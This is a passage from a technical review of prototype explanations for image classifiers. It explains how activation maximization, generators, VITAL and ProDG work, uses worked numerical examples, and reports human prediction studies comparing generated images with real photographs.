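The choice matters even more with photographs, because the pixel-by-pixel average of many sparrow photographs is a blur. Averages also make little sense for some features of simple figures. Medin and Schaffer note that people who have seen red and blue figures do not act as if they had seen purple ones, so the most common value is a better summary for colour. Lupyan points out that robins are "hardly average" birds, so the bird people find most typical need not be average in any sense.

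A medoid can also partly reflect the model. Poché and colleagues explain that one can select prototypes in the model's latent space instead of comparing the raw inputs. The medoid then depends on which photographs the network represents similarly. But it does not depend on the final weights that turn a latent vector into a sparrow score, so it leaves out part of how the model decides.

### The argument for prototypes

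Poché and colleagues recommend explaining models through examples because people naturally learn and reason from examples. For prototypes, the argument needs three premises:

1. People grasp a category through its typical members.
2. The item shown is typical of what the model treats as the class.
3. The viewer can tell which of the item's features matter to the model.

If all three are true, the viewer should come to understand the class.

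Exemplar theory casts doubt on the idea that people grasp categories through typical members. If people classify things by comparing them with many remembered cases, a single picture gives them little information about a category. Suppose someone sorting Medin and Schaffer's nine cards knows only the prototypes, 1111 for set A and 0000 for set B, and assigns each card to the prototype it matches on more features. This person would sort six cards correctly but could not decide about 1010, 1100 and 0110, which match both prototypes equally well.

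Typical examples are still useful even if exemplar theory is right. Evans and Green (2006) point out that typicality effects are real, despite the faults in early explanations of them. *Nature of Categories*, a chapter in an open textbook, cites research by Mervis and Pani that found people learned categories more easily when given typical examples. The objection mainly shows that one example may not be enough and people may also need to see some less typical cases.

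### Whether the item is typical for the model

An image chosen for its high score may not be typical of its class. In the example with four numbers, the highest-scoring member was 10, and an unrestricted search would have chosen a number even farther from the data. Similarly, if a classifier's sparrow score rises with the number of streaks on the breast, the highest-scoring image may show more streaks than any real sparrow has.

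Barsalou's categories suggest a defence of such images. A food with an extreme number of calories is a good example of what to avoid on a diet, and it makes clear that calories are what matter. Similarly, a bird with far too many streaks might reveal that streaks raise the score. This works only if viewers know that the image is extreme. If they think it is typical, they may conclude that the classifier would reject a sparrow with only a few streaks. The potassium study is a reason to worry about this, because people generalise most readily from examples they consider typical.

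Showing the most central photograph in the data avoids extremes but may hide what the model responds to. For the classifier that relied on copyright tags, the most central horse picture could easily have had no tag, since most of the pictures had none. Though typical, that picture would have wrongly suggested that the classifier recognised horses.

Even several typical examples, such as a row of typical sparrow photographs, could make a class look more uniform than it is. Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only two. People who heard about these results often insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, and Rosch and Mervis suggest that this was probably because they were thinking of the best examples. Some researchers therefore also show criticisms, which are real examples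 that the prototypes represent badly.

### Whether the viewer can tell what matters

Even a perfectly typical item has many features, and the model may use only some of them. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A viewer may think that the colour makes them similar, while the model responds to the shape. A single prototype has the same problem. If the prototype of a class is a red ball, at least four rules fit it:

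| Rule the model might follow | Red ball | Green ball | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must be red | Yes | No | Yes |
| It must be round | Yes | Yes | No |
| It must be red and round | Yes | No | No |
| It must be red or round | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The red ball belongs to the class under every rule, so it cannot help the viewer choose between them. If only colour and shape can matter, the viewer can identify the rule by also seeing the model's answers for a green ball and a red cube. A photograph has many other features, such as lighting and background, and the viewer has to think of the right one to test it.

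A program can do part of this work. Poché and colleagues describe a method by Nauta and co-authors for classifiers that compare images with stored prototypes. The method changes an image's hue, shape or another characteristic and measures how much the similarity score changes. If changing the shape affects the score much more than changing the hue, shape matters more to that comparison. The viewer needs the changed images and their scores to learn this, because the prototype alone doesn't show which characteristics matter.

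Viewers can also compare the prototypes of rival classes. Lupyan notes that wings help to distinguish birds from other animals, whereas eyes do not, because other animals have eyes too. But wings do not help if the only choices are sparrow, finch and crow. Someone who sees all three prototypes side by side can rule out the features they share and focus on those that differ, such as the shape of the bill. This narrows down which features might distinguish the classes but does not identify them for certain, since the three pictures may also differ in their backgrounds.

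Viewers have to rely on what they know to choose among the remaining differences. Some psychologists hold that categories work like small theories, so people who know that wings enable flight understand why wings matter for being a bird. This knowledge may mislead viewers about a classifier that has learned to recognize sparrows by the twig under them instead of by their bills.

Finally, the three premises support a weaker conclusion than the argument's, because a viewer could meet all three conditions and still understand only the clearest cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students all knew what a typical piece of furniture was but disagreed about whether bookends are furniture. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same photograph of bookends, but nobody could learn that answer from a picture of a chair.

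### Five requirements

These objections suggest five requirements for a prototype, or a set of prototypes, meant to explain a class. It should be readable, so that the viewer can recognise what it shows. It should be representative of the inputs that the model assigns to the class, not an extreme case that looks ordinary. It should be faithful to the model, so that a model that represents the class differently would lead to a different prototype. It should cover the variety within the class. And it should make clear which features count.

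Blandfort and colleagues propose three criteria for any analysis of how a person or a model interprets inputs. The results should be reliable, be simple to understand, and account for as much of the variation in the data as possible. They note that the last criterion is hard to apply to prototypes, because it is unclear how to measure how much of a model's behaviour a few examples explain. Reliability also helps to check whether a prototype is representative, because if a slightly different sample of photographs leads to a completely different prototype, the original probably did not represent the class well.

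The five kinds of prototype have different strengths. A medoid is a real photograph, so it is usually readable, but it may reflect the data more than the model. The input that a model scores highest is faithful in that it depends on the model's own scores, but it may be unreadable or far from typical. A learned vector is part of the model's calculation, but people cannot read it until somebody finds an image to represent it, and that image may have features that the vector does not capture. None of the five covers a varied class with a single example. Adding more examples helps but also gives the viewer more features to compare.

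## Prototypes generated by maximizing a class score

Activation maximization generates a prototype instead of selecting one from existing photographs. It searches for the input that maximizes a chosen unit or class output, usually by gradient ascent from a blank or random image. The search changes only the pixels and keeps the classifier's weights fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

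Constructed images can help separate features that usually occur together. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass does not show whether the classifier responds to the grass. But Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) point out in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* that if a search starting from random pixels produces a lawn mower with grass, the grass probably matters to the classifier.

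The result depends heavily on the objective, the quantity that the search maximizes. Montavon and colleagues work through three objectives, building up to a realistic prototype. An example with single-number inputs shows what each objective does.

### Penalizing large values

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common. The members of A follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 2 and variance 1, and those of B follow one with mean −2 and variance 1. A classifier that has learned this perfectly gives

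p(A | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x))

The probability is 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.9997 at x = 2. It keeps rising as x increases, so a search that maximizes it never stops, even though members of A with x above 6 are extremely rare.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for large inputs:

maximize log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in x, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the search stops where the pull of the classifier equals the pull of the penalty:

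4 / (1 + e^(4x)) = 2λx

The prototype is about 1.26 with λ = 0.01, 0.80 with λ = 0.1, and 0.37 with λ = 1. All three values lie between the classes, short of A's mean of 2. Setting λ to about 0.00034 would put the prototype at the mean, but nobody could choose that value without already knowing the mean.

For images, zero usually means gray, so the penalty favours gray. Montavon and colleagues describe the resulting prototypes as mostly gray, with a few edges and patches of colour in important places. The prototypes produce a strong class response but often look unnatural.

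With little or no penalty, the search tends to fill the image with fine noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that a network's gradients are often largest for fine, rapidly alternating patterns. People barely notice these patterns, but networks are sensitive to them, which is also why adversarial attacks work. Researchers therefore added penalties for differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation), or shifted the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survived. *SALVE* (2025) still combines the squared penalty with total variation to picture features found by a sparse autoencoder. But smoothing also removes genuine fine detail, such as edges.

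### Scores and probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw class score instead of the softmax probability because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. They wanted the search to focus on the class in question. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the images were less clear.

The choice makes a large difference in the example. The scores 2x for A and −2x for B give exactly the probabilities above. Maximizing 2x − λx² puts the prototype at 1/λ, which is 100, 10 and 1 for the three penalties used earlier.

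Different raw scores can produce the same probabilities, so a prototype based on scores can differ between two classifiers that behave identically. For example, a classifier with a score of 4x for A and 0 for B gives the same probabilities as one with a score of 0 for A and −4x for B. Maximizing the score for A favors larger values of x in the first classifier, but in the second that score is the same for every input, so the search has no direction to follow.

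Maximizing a class's probability instead of its score may better show how a classifier separates similar classes. When Nguyen and colleagues maximized scores, their images for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable. When they maximized probabilities in preliminary tests, the images for the two classes had distinct patterns, though the researchers could not yet fully interpret them.

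### Adding a model of the data

The squared penalty is a crude way to keep the search near realistic inputs. Montavon and colleagues replace it with a model of the probability density p(x), which they call an expert:

maximize log p(class | x) + log p(x)

Bayes' rule shows what this finds. The density of inputs within a class is

p(x | class) = p(class | x) · p(x) / p(class)

and taking logarithms gives

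log p(x | class) = log p(class | x) + log p(x) − log p(class)

The last term is the same for every x, so it does not change where the maximum is. The search therefore finds the most likely member of the class if the classifier and the density model are both accurate. In the example, p(x) is the average of the two bell curves. Multiplying it by p(A | x) gives half of A's curve, which peaks at 2.

When an input contains many numbers, the most likely member of a class may not look typical. Suppose the 49,152 values in a colour photograph varied independently around their averages, each with variance 1. Nearly every photograph would then be a distance of about 222 from the average photograph. The average would still be the most likely single image, but it would be far smoother than any real member of the class.

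Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, count this mismatch among the biases of activation maximization. They propose drawing many samples from a density proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where s(x) is the score of interest and β (beta) sets how strongly it counts. They prove that, of all distributions with a given average score, this one stays closest to natural images by a standard measure called KL divergence. If s(x) is log p(class | x) and β is 1, it is the density of the class itself. In the example, the samples would scatter around 2, with about 95 percent of them between 0 and 4, so they would show the variety of the class as well as its peak. Zhou and colleagues used the method on features inside DINOv3, a recent vision model.

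### Searching through a generator

An accurate density model for photographs is hard to learn and can be hard to maximize. A generator avoids this difficulty. It is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search changes the code z instead of the pixels:

maximize log p(class | g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

Here g(z) is the image that the generator makes from the code z. In ordinary use, the codes come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the penalty favours likely codes.

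Montavon and colleagues warn that a likely code does not always give a likely input. In the example, a perfect generator could turn normally distributed codes into the mixture of A and B while keeping them in order. The middle code, 0, which is also the most likely, would then become the middle input, x = 0. This input lies in the gap between the classes, where the density is only about a quarter of its value at 2. Even with λ = 1/2, which makes the penalty match the true density of the codes, the prototype would be about 1.02 instead of 2.

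Nguyen and colleagues used a generator trained to rebuild photographs from a code, the 4,096 numbers in a late layer of a network much like AlexNet. They adjusted the code to maximize a neuron's raw activation, with a very small penalty on the code and each number kept within roughly the range that real photographs produce. The images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, but the researchers had chosen the penalty and other settings that made the images look best. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was.

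A generator this good might make the images realistic by itself, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the classifier contributed. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and randomly reassembled for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the prototypes of the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, while those of the ordinary classes often looked normal.

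This is good evidence that the classifier shapes the images, but it does not show that the generator could depict every peculiarity of a classifier, because these changes affected whole classes and were easy to see. Image quality also declined for networks whose design differed more from the one used to train the generator.

### Realistic pictures can hide faults

If the density model is weak, the search can find inputs unlike anything in the data. A density model that is too strong, or overfitted to a particular set of images, can produce good-looking pictures that hide the classifier's failures.

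The example shows that even an exact density model can hide a serious fault. Suppose a second classifier puts the boundary between the classes at −1 instead of 0:

p(A | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x + 1)))

It wrongly assigns about 16 percent of B's members to A, compared with about 2 percent for the correct classifier. Starting each search at 0 gives these prototypes for A:

| What restrains the search | Correct classifier | Faulty classifier |
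|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |
| Penalty with λ = 0.01 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| True density of the data | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the true density, the two prototypes agree to two decimal places. Both classifiers give near-certain predictions for inputs near 2, so the density determines where the search stops. The penalties clearly separate the classifiers. For example, at 0.18 the faulty classifier gives A a probability of 99 percent, although only about two thirds of inputs there belong to A.

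Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing the density model to suit the purpose. Someone checking a classifier should avoid an overfitted density model and may do best with a slightly weak one, such as a preference for natural colours. Someone who already trusts the classifier and wants to learn about the class should worry more about a density model that is too weak, since the resulting prototype could be far from any real member of the class.

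People often don't know whether the classifier is right, which is why they want to look at its prototypes. They could run the search with several strengths of density model and compare the results. If a feature appears only when the density model is weak, it may be an artefact of the search or a real fault in the classifier, and they can test which by adding the feature to ordinary photographs.

Strong image generators can still expose some of a classifier's faults. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels. A language model fills gaps in a sentence, and a diffusion model turns noise into a picture guided by that sentence. The search adjusts the words to maximize the log probability of the class. Another model then describes what the successful pictures have in common. Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method on data sets with known biases,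 including one in which each bird species tends to appear against a particular background, either land or water.

The method is well suited to finding this kind of bias because ordinary words can describe it and the image model can draw it. A response to fine noise would be much harder to find. Zhou and colleagues make the related criticism that a text prompt cannot express everything that activates a feature.

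How tightly to constrain a prototype also depends on the kind of image. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, used activation maximization to look for biases and shortcuts in classifiers of everyday photographs, with encouraging results. On medical images, simple activation maximization did not give enough insight, and a network's accuracy could improve while its prototypes became harder to interpret.

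### Classes with several kinds of member

A single prototype cannot represent a class whose members form separate groups. Suppose half of A's members now lie around −6, on the far side of B, while the rest stay around 2. The density of A then has two equally high peaks. A search with the true density will end at 2 if it starts above −2, and at −6 if it starts below. The average of the whole class is −2, the centre of B.

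Image classes often contain several kinds of image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of grocery stores, which appear in ImageNet as shopfronts, rows of fruit and scenes with a cashier. They suggest that a single search mixes these kinds because different areas of the generated image develop towards different ones. Simonyan and colleagues had already noticed that one generated image could combine several aspects of a class.

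The multifaceted method keeps the objective and changes the starting point:

1. Run the class's training images, about 1,300 of them, through the network and record their latent vectors.
2. Reduce the vectors to two dimensions and sort them into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Start one search from each average.

The searches produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, for instance, and of a cinema's seats and façade. Some of the grocery store pictures revealed an overlap between classes. The network ranked "custard apple" first for one and "fig" first for another, with "grocery store" second both times. Many real photographs in the grocery store class also show little but fruit.

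The method requires an assumption about how many kinds of input there are, and it takes those kinds from the training images. It will therefore miss a kind of input that gets a high class score but never appears in those images. Starting from random images avoids this restriction, but earlier researchers found that random starts usually led to the same picture.

Variety within a class can also explain why some prototypes look odd. With the generator, Nguyen and colleagues often got a school bus at the side of the image, or a patch of fur instead of a whole dog. Only 2 percent of the training photographs of school buses showed the whole bus in a standard view, compared with 31 percent for table lamps, whose prototypes came out well. When the researchers moved the standard views from five such classes into separate new classes and trained a new network, the prototypes of the new classes showed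 whole objects.

### From the class to one input

Sometimes only part of a class matters, such as patients at one stage of a disease. In such cases, Montavon and colleagues suggest keeping the search near a reference input x₀ by subtracting a further penalty, η‖x − x₀‖², where η (eta) sets the penalty's strength.

In the original example, take x₀ = 1 and use the true density. The prototype is then

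x = (2 + 2η) / (1 + 2η)

The prototype moves from 2 with no penalty to 1.5 when η is 0.5, 1.09 when η is 5, and 1.01 when η is 50. A strong penalty therefore produces nearly the reference input, which the user already had.

For a single input, it is therefore more useful to ask which of its features make it representative of the class. A heatmap is one way to show those features, so the search for a prototype becomes an explanation in the narrow sense.

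### Newer objectives

Methods that worked on the networks of the early 2010s often failed on later ones, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that prototypes for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than natural images do.

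Their solution uses the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognize objects mainly by the phases. Fel and colleagues fix every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and let the search change only the phases:

maximize the average class score of the image, over random crops and added noise

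There is no λ to choose, because every candidate image automatically has a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. This restriction is fairly weak, since many meaningless images have the same balance, so the classifier still has considerable influence over the result.

Realism and a high score still conflict. On one vision transformer, removing the random crops and the noise raised the average class score from 5.05 to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural balance to reveal a misleading feature that the classifier uses.

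In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found a more basic problem with the phase method, which is that the networks that had guided the search misclassified most of the resulting prototypes. A ResNet50 assigned only 29 percent of them to the intended class, and a large vision transformer 44 percent. This may be because the search raises the score of one class without holding down the others.

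VITAL matches the activations of real reference images, such as random photographs of the class, instead of maximizing the class score. It searches for an image whose activations in each channel have a similar distribution to those of the reference images. It measures the difference by sorting both sets of activations and comparing them in order.

Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are typically 0, 1 and 5 in the reference images. A generated image with activations of 4, 0 and 2 is close, because sorting them gives 0, 2 and 4, a mean squared difference of 0.67. An image that repeats the pattern everywhere, with activations of 5, 5 and 5, has a difference of 13.7. VITAL penalizes this repetition, which activation maximization would favour. Small penalties for total variation and large pixel values remove the remaining noise.

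The ResNet50 assigned 99.9 percent of the images VITAL generated for it to the intended class, and the vision transformer assigned 99.8 percent of its images correctly. CLIP, which was not used in the search, correctly classified 67 percent of the ResNet50 images, close to its 69 percent for real photographs.

These results show that the pictures are recognizable, but VITAL's basic objective for a class only matches activations in earlier layers to those of photographs that people have labelled. It does not include the class score, so a fault in the final weights, like the misplaced boundary in the example, would not change the prototype. For units inside the network, VITAL also uses layer-wise relevance propagation to weight each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit. Görgün and colleagues tried the same weighting for classes, which makes the prototype depend on the final weights.

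Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, generate prototypes for a classifier's channels without using any of its original data, which may be private. They keep an image generator called FLUX fixed and adjust the numerical form of the text prompt that guides it. Instead of a class score, the search maximizes a channel's purity:

purity = the channel's highest activation / the length of the vector of all channels' activations at that position

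If two channels have activations of 3 and 4 at a position, the vector's length is 5 and the purity of the second channel is 0.8. If the first activation falls to 0, the second channel's purity rises to 1. The objective also keeps the prompt near its starting point and rewards differences between images made for the same channel.

Because a channel often responds to several things, ProDG also learns to recombine the channels into new ones with higher purity. It applies the inverse of this change to the classifier's final weights, so predictions stay the same. To explain a decision, it selects the new channels that contributed most to the predicted class and shows generated images for each.

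This guarantees that the recombined classifier gives the original answers, but not that the pictures show what its channels respond to, although Borycki and colleagues say that it guarantees faithfulness. Purity is a ratio, so activations of 0 and 0.1 score as well as 0 and 4, and an image can be pure while barely activating the channel. Each prompt also starts from a class name, and the objective discourages moving far from it. Borycki and colleagues accept that FLUX may fail to draw concepts outside its training, and that specialized fields would need their own generators.

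## What people learn from generated prototypes and from real images

A generated image can look realistic and get a high score from the model without helping people understand the model much. Researchers test what people learn from such images by showing them to participants, who then predict the model's responses to new photographs, a form of forward simulation. The usual comparison is with real photographs that also strongly activate the chosen unit. These are easy to obtain by running the model on a large collection of photographs and keeping the ones with the highest activations. Most of the experiments study channels inside a network, so their results apply only indirectly to class prototypes.

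### Choosing the photograph that excites a channel

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) studied Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In a typical trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excite one channel and nine that barely excite it. The participant also saw two new photographs, one with very high activation and the other with very low activation, and had to pick the one that excites the channel. Guessing would be right half the time. The examples were either real photographs or images generated by a widely used method that Chris Olah and co-authors published in 2017.

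Ten people who knew this kind of network took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. They were right in 82 ± 4 percent of trials with generated images and 92 ± 2 percent with real ones (margins are two standard errors). Without any examples, they did little better than chance. Real images also made them more confident and their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the real photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the generated images.

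A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of examples:

| Examples for each channel | Participants | Correct with generated images | Correct with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest | 23 | 65% | 73% |

The last row is closest to the usual way of presenting a prototype, as one picture per class. A single image of either kind helped, but participants still made many mistakes. Showing the full set instead of one example added 18 points with real images and only 7 with generated ones.

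The 13 lay participants did about as well as the 10 experts. In the first experiment, channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. The poor results with generated images are therefore hard to attribute to inexperienced viewers or an unlucky choice of channels.

However, the test photographs were extreme cases. In the trials with nine examples, the exciting photograph ranked among roughly the top 110 of 50,000, and the other was among the 20 lowest. Borowski and colleagues chose such photographs to see how well people could do at best, and warn that the results may not hold for less extreme ones.

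Real examples may also have had an unfair advantage, because they came from the same collection as the test photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a model treats natural inputs. That justifies testing with natural photographs, but people can still score well without knowing which feature matters. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still choose correctly between a dog and a truck.

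### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of generated images have argued that these images are especially good at separating features like these, as in the earlier example of a lawn mower and grass. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people benefit from this.

The researchers took photographs that strongly excite a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies of each. In each copy, they filled a 90-by-90-pixel square with the square's average colour, placing it where it lowered the channel's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. For the channel that responds to dogs' eyes, the right choice would be the copy with the eyes visible, so knowing only that the channel has something to do with dogs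 would not be enough.

The experiment involved 323 online workers and two of the researchers. The online workers were right 67 ± 4 percent of the time with generated images, compared with 60 ± 3 percent without any examples. They did equally well with real photographs (66 to 67 percent), with a mixture of real and generated images, and with real photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers, so carelessness among the workers cannot explain much of the result.

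Even the modest gain over no examples may overstate what people learned. Without knowing anything about the channel, a person could have been right about 63 percent of the time by always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered, or by always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. People shown the best examples scored about four points higher than that.

The experiment does not support the claim that generated images reveal causes better than real images, but real images also no longer had the advantage they had in the easier task. Part of the difficulty came from the photographs, since people tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effects. A square of fixed size may also cover the important feature poorly.

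### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Inception V1 dates from 2014, and researchers had reason to hope that later networks would be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it might give each feature its own. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like those of people. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of task, with two whole photographs, on nine networks. These had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

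With real images, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than Inception V1, and the most recent designs did slightly worse, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Real images were more useful than generated ones in every network for which the researchers had both. They generated none for vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. Generated images were much more useful for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks than for the ordinary version of the same network, but still far less useful than real ones. The results do not cover the largest vision models of the time, whose weights were not public.

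For two of the networks, the researchers then replaced the test photographs that had the most extreme activations with ones from around the 99th percentile, and kept the same examples. Accuracy dropped sharply with real images and fell almost to chance with generated ones. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do, so people had trouble even with responses that would ordinarily count as strong. This confirms, for both kinds of image, the worry about extremes in the first experiment.

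The harder test would be unfair if the photographs that activate the unit most strongly formed a separate group and activated it for a different reason. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such a group and found that activations tapered off smoothly. This makes the objection less likely but does not refute it, because a smooth distribution can contain several kinds of photograph. The subject can change with activation strength, as it did for the neuron that responded most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages.

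### How generated images pass through a network

Prediction tests measure what people learn, but they don't show why generated images are less helpful. The network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for the class outputs of Inception V1, again using the 2017 method. If a generated image of a cat shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

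For each layer, they recorded the activations produced by two images and calculated the rank correlation, which is high if the same units tend to be the most active for both. They put the results on a scale with two fixed points:

similarity = (r_generated − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_generated is the average correlation between a generated image of a class and photographs of that class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose in one layer the correlation is 0.50 between photographs of two cats, 0.30 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between a generated cat and a photograph of a cat. The similarity is then (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1, so in that layer the generated cat resembles a real cat only slightly more than an aeroplane does.

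The measured similarity was close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A difference in the earliest layers would not matter much, because these respond to simple properties such as colours and edges, and a generated image may well have unusual colours. But the similarity was also low in middle layers that earlier research had linked to more complex patterns and parts of objects.

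Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence supports the somewhat weaker conclusion that a generated image can reach a high class score through a largely different pattern of activity from the one natural images produce. This is a good reason not to treat the generated image as a typical member of the class. The feature it depicts might still raise the score in real photographs, and a correlation across a whole layer cannot rule that out. The published results also concern one network and one way of generating images, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the same check on new methods.

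Real photographs pass the check automatically because the network processes them as it does other photographs, but passing does not make them trustworthy explanations. Geirhos and colleagues note that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its generated images, or the real images that excite it most strongly, are misleading.

### When the extremes are enough

The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues, described earlier as a limit on what a few prototypes can establish, assumes that inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 and that a function f gives each input a value in the same range. Even if the user knows both extremes of f exactly, no rule for predicting f on other inputs can guarantee an error of less than half the difference between the highest and lowest values.

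Seeing only a function's lowest and highest points isn't enough to predict the values in between. Suppose a user is shown that a function of one number has its lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and its highest, 1, at x = 1. The function could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise in a straight line to 1, or it could rise in a straight line to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. The user sees the same extremes in both cases and so has to make the same prediction for x = 0.5, where the true value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Any prediction will be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

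Neural networks can compute both functions, and neither function ever decreases, so knowing that f is a neural network or that it never decreases doesn't help the user. Knowing that f is convex, or bowl-shaped, helps a little, because the lower bound on the largest error falls to a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how fast f can change helps only if the limit is tight. Geirhos and colleagues could guarantee perfect prediction only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single variable.

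Their remarks on linear functions of several variables point to an exception. The two models described earlier, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.1 and 0.9, have identical prototypes. If the search also subtracts the penalty λ‖x‖² with λ = 0.5, the prototypes become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which equal the models' weights. A penalty can thus make a prototype more informative as well as more natural, but only a user who knows that the model is linear can read the weights from the prototype.

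The theorem concerns guarantees and worst cases, so a particular generated image could still help people with most photographs, consistent with the 82 percent in the first experiment. The theorem does not give real images an advantage either, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can share their five or ten highest-scoring inputs and still differ greatly near those inputs. A few examples might still be enough for networks designed to have a simpler structure.

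### Studies of newer generated images

All the prediction results so far concern images made with the 2017 method or close variants of it, and newer methods produce much clearer pictures. Their developers have also run studies with people, but the studies measure different things:

| Study | What participants did | What this measures | Comparison with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, 174 people | Chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph the model favours | Prediction | No |
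| Görgün and colleagues, 58 people | Rated how well images fitted a class name or a set of real images, and described images in words | Resemblance and recognition | Only as a standard to match |
| Görgün and colleagues, 42 people | Chose between partly covered copies | Prediction | No |
| Borycki and colleagues, number of people not reported | Rated resemblance and coherence, and chose the explanation they thought best | Resemblance and liking | Yes |
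| Borycki and colleagues, same survey | Chose the set of generated images that fitted a photograph | Recognition | No |

Fel and colleagues used the covered-square task to test their phase method, which fixes the strength of each wave pattern in the image. They tested it on the class outputs of three networks, of which the vision transformer was the hardest to predict. People who saw images from the phase method predicted the model significantly better than people who saw images from the 2017 method, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no examples. This is good evidence that how an image is generated affects what people learn from it. Fel and colleagues suggest that earlier generated images did worse than real ones partly because they looked unrealistic, but they had no group that saw real images, so they could not test whether images from the phase method work as well as real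 ones.

In the larger study of VITAL, the method that matches a network's activations to those of real images, the 58 participants rated its images much higher than those from earlier methods. When they described images without knowing the class, their words were also closer to the class name for VITAL's images. These results are useful for anyone who wants recognizable pictures, but VITAL aims for resemblance to real images, so the high ratings mainly confirm that it succeeded. Correctly describing a picture as espresso doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the coffee or the cup.

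The smaller study of VITAL did measure prediction. For nine neurons inside a ResNet50, participants chose correctly 95 percent of the time with VITAL, 89 percent with the phase method and 87 percent with the 2017 method. For four class outputs, both VITAL and another method that uses the network's stored statistics reached 100 percent. These figures are far above the 67 percent that Zimmermann and colleagues found for Inception V1, but the networks, neurons and photographs were different. This version of the task was probably much easier, since even the 2017 method reached 87 percent.

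The survey on ProDG, a method that adjusts the prompt of an image generator, compared it with two methods that explain decisions with pieces of real photographs. Participants ranked the three methods by how well they seemed to reflect the model's decision. ProDG had the best average rank, 1.85, and the other two had 1.95 and 2.20. The gaps are small, and the significance tests that Borycki and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with the ranks. Participants also could not know how the model really decided, so their rankings show which explanations they found convincing.

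In another part of the survey, participants saw a photograph and chose between images that ProDG had generated from the names of strongly activated classes and images generated from the names of random classes. For ImageNet, they chose the images of strongly activated classes 73 percent of the time, which is better than chance. But a good image generator could produce the same result by drawing the named class well, whatever the classifier had learned about it.

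These studies show that the new generated images improve on older ones. Neither of the two studies that measured how well people predict a model included real photographs as examples, so they don't show that the new images help people predict better than photographs do.

### What each kind of image can show

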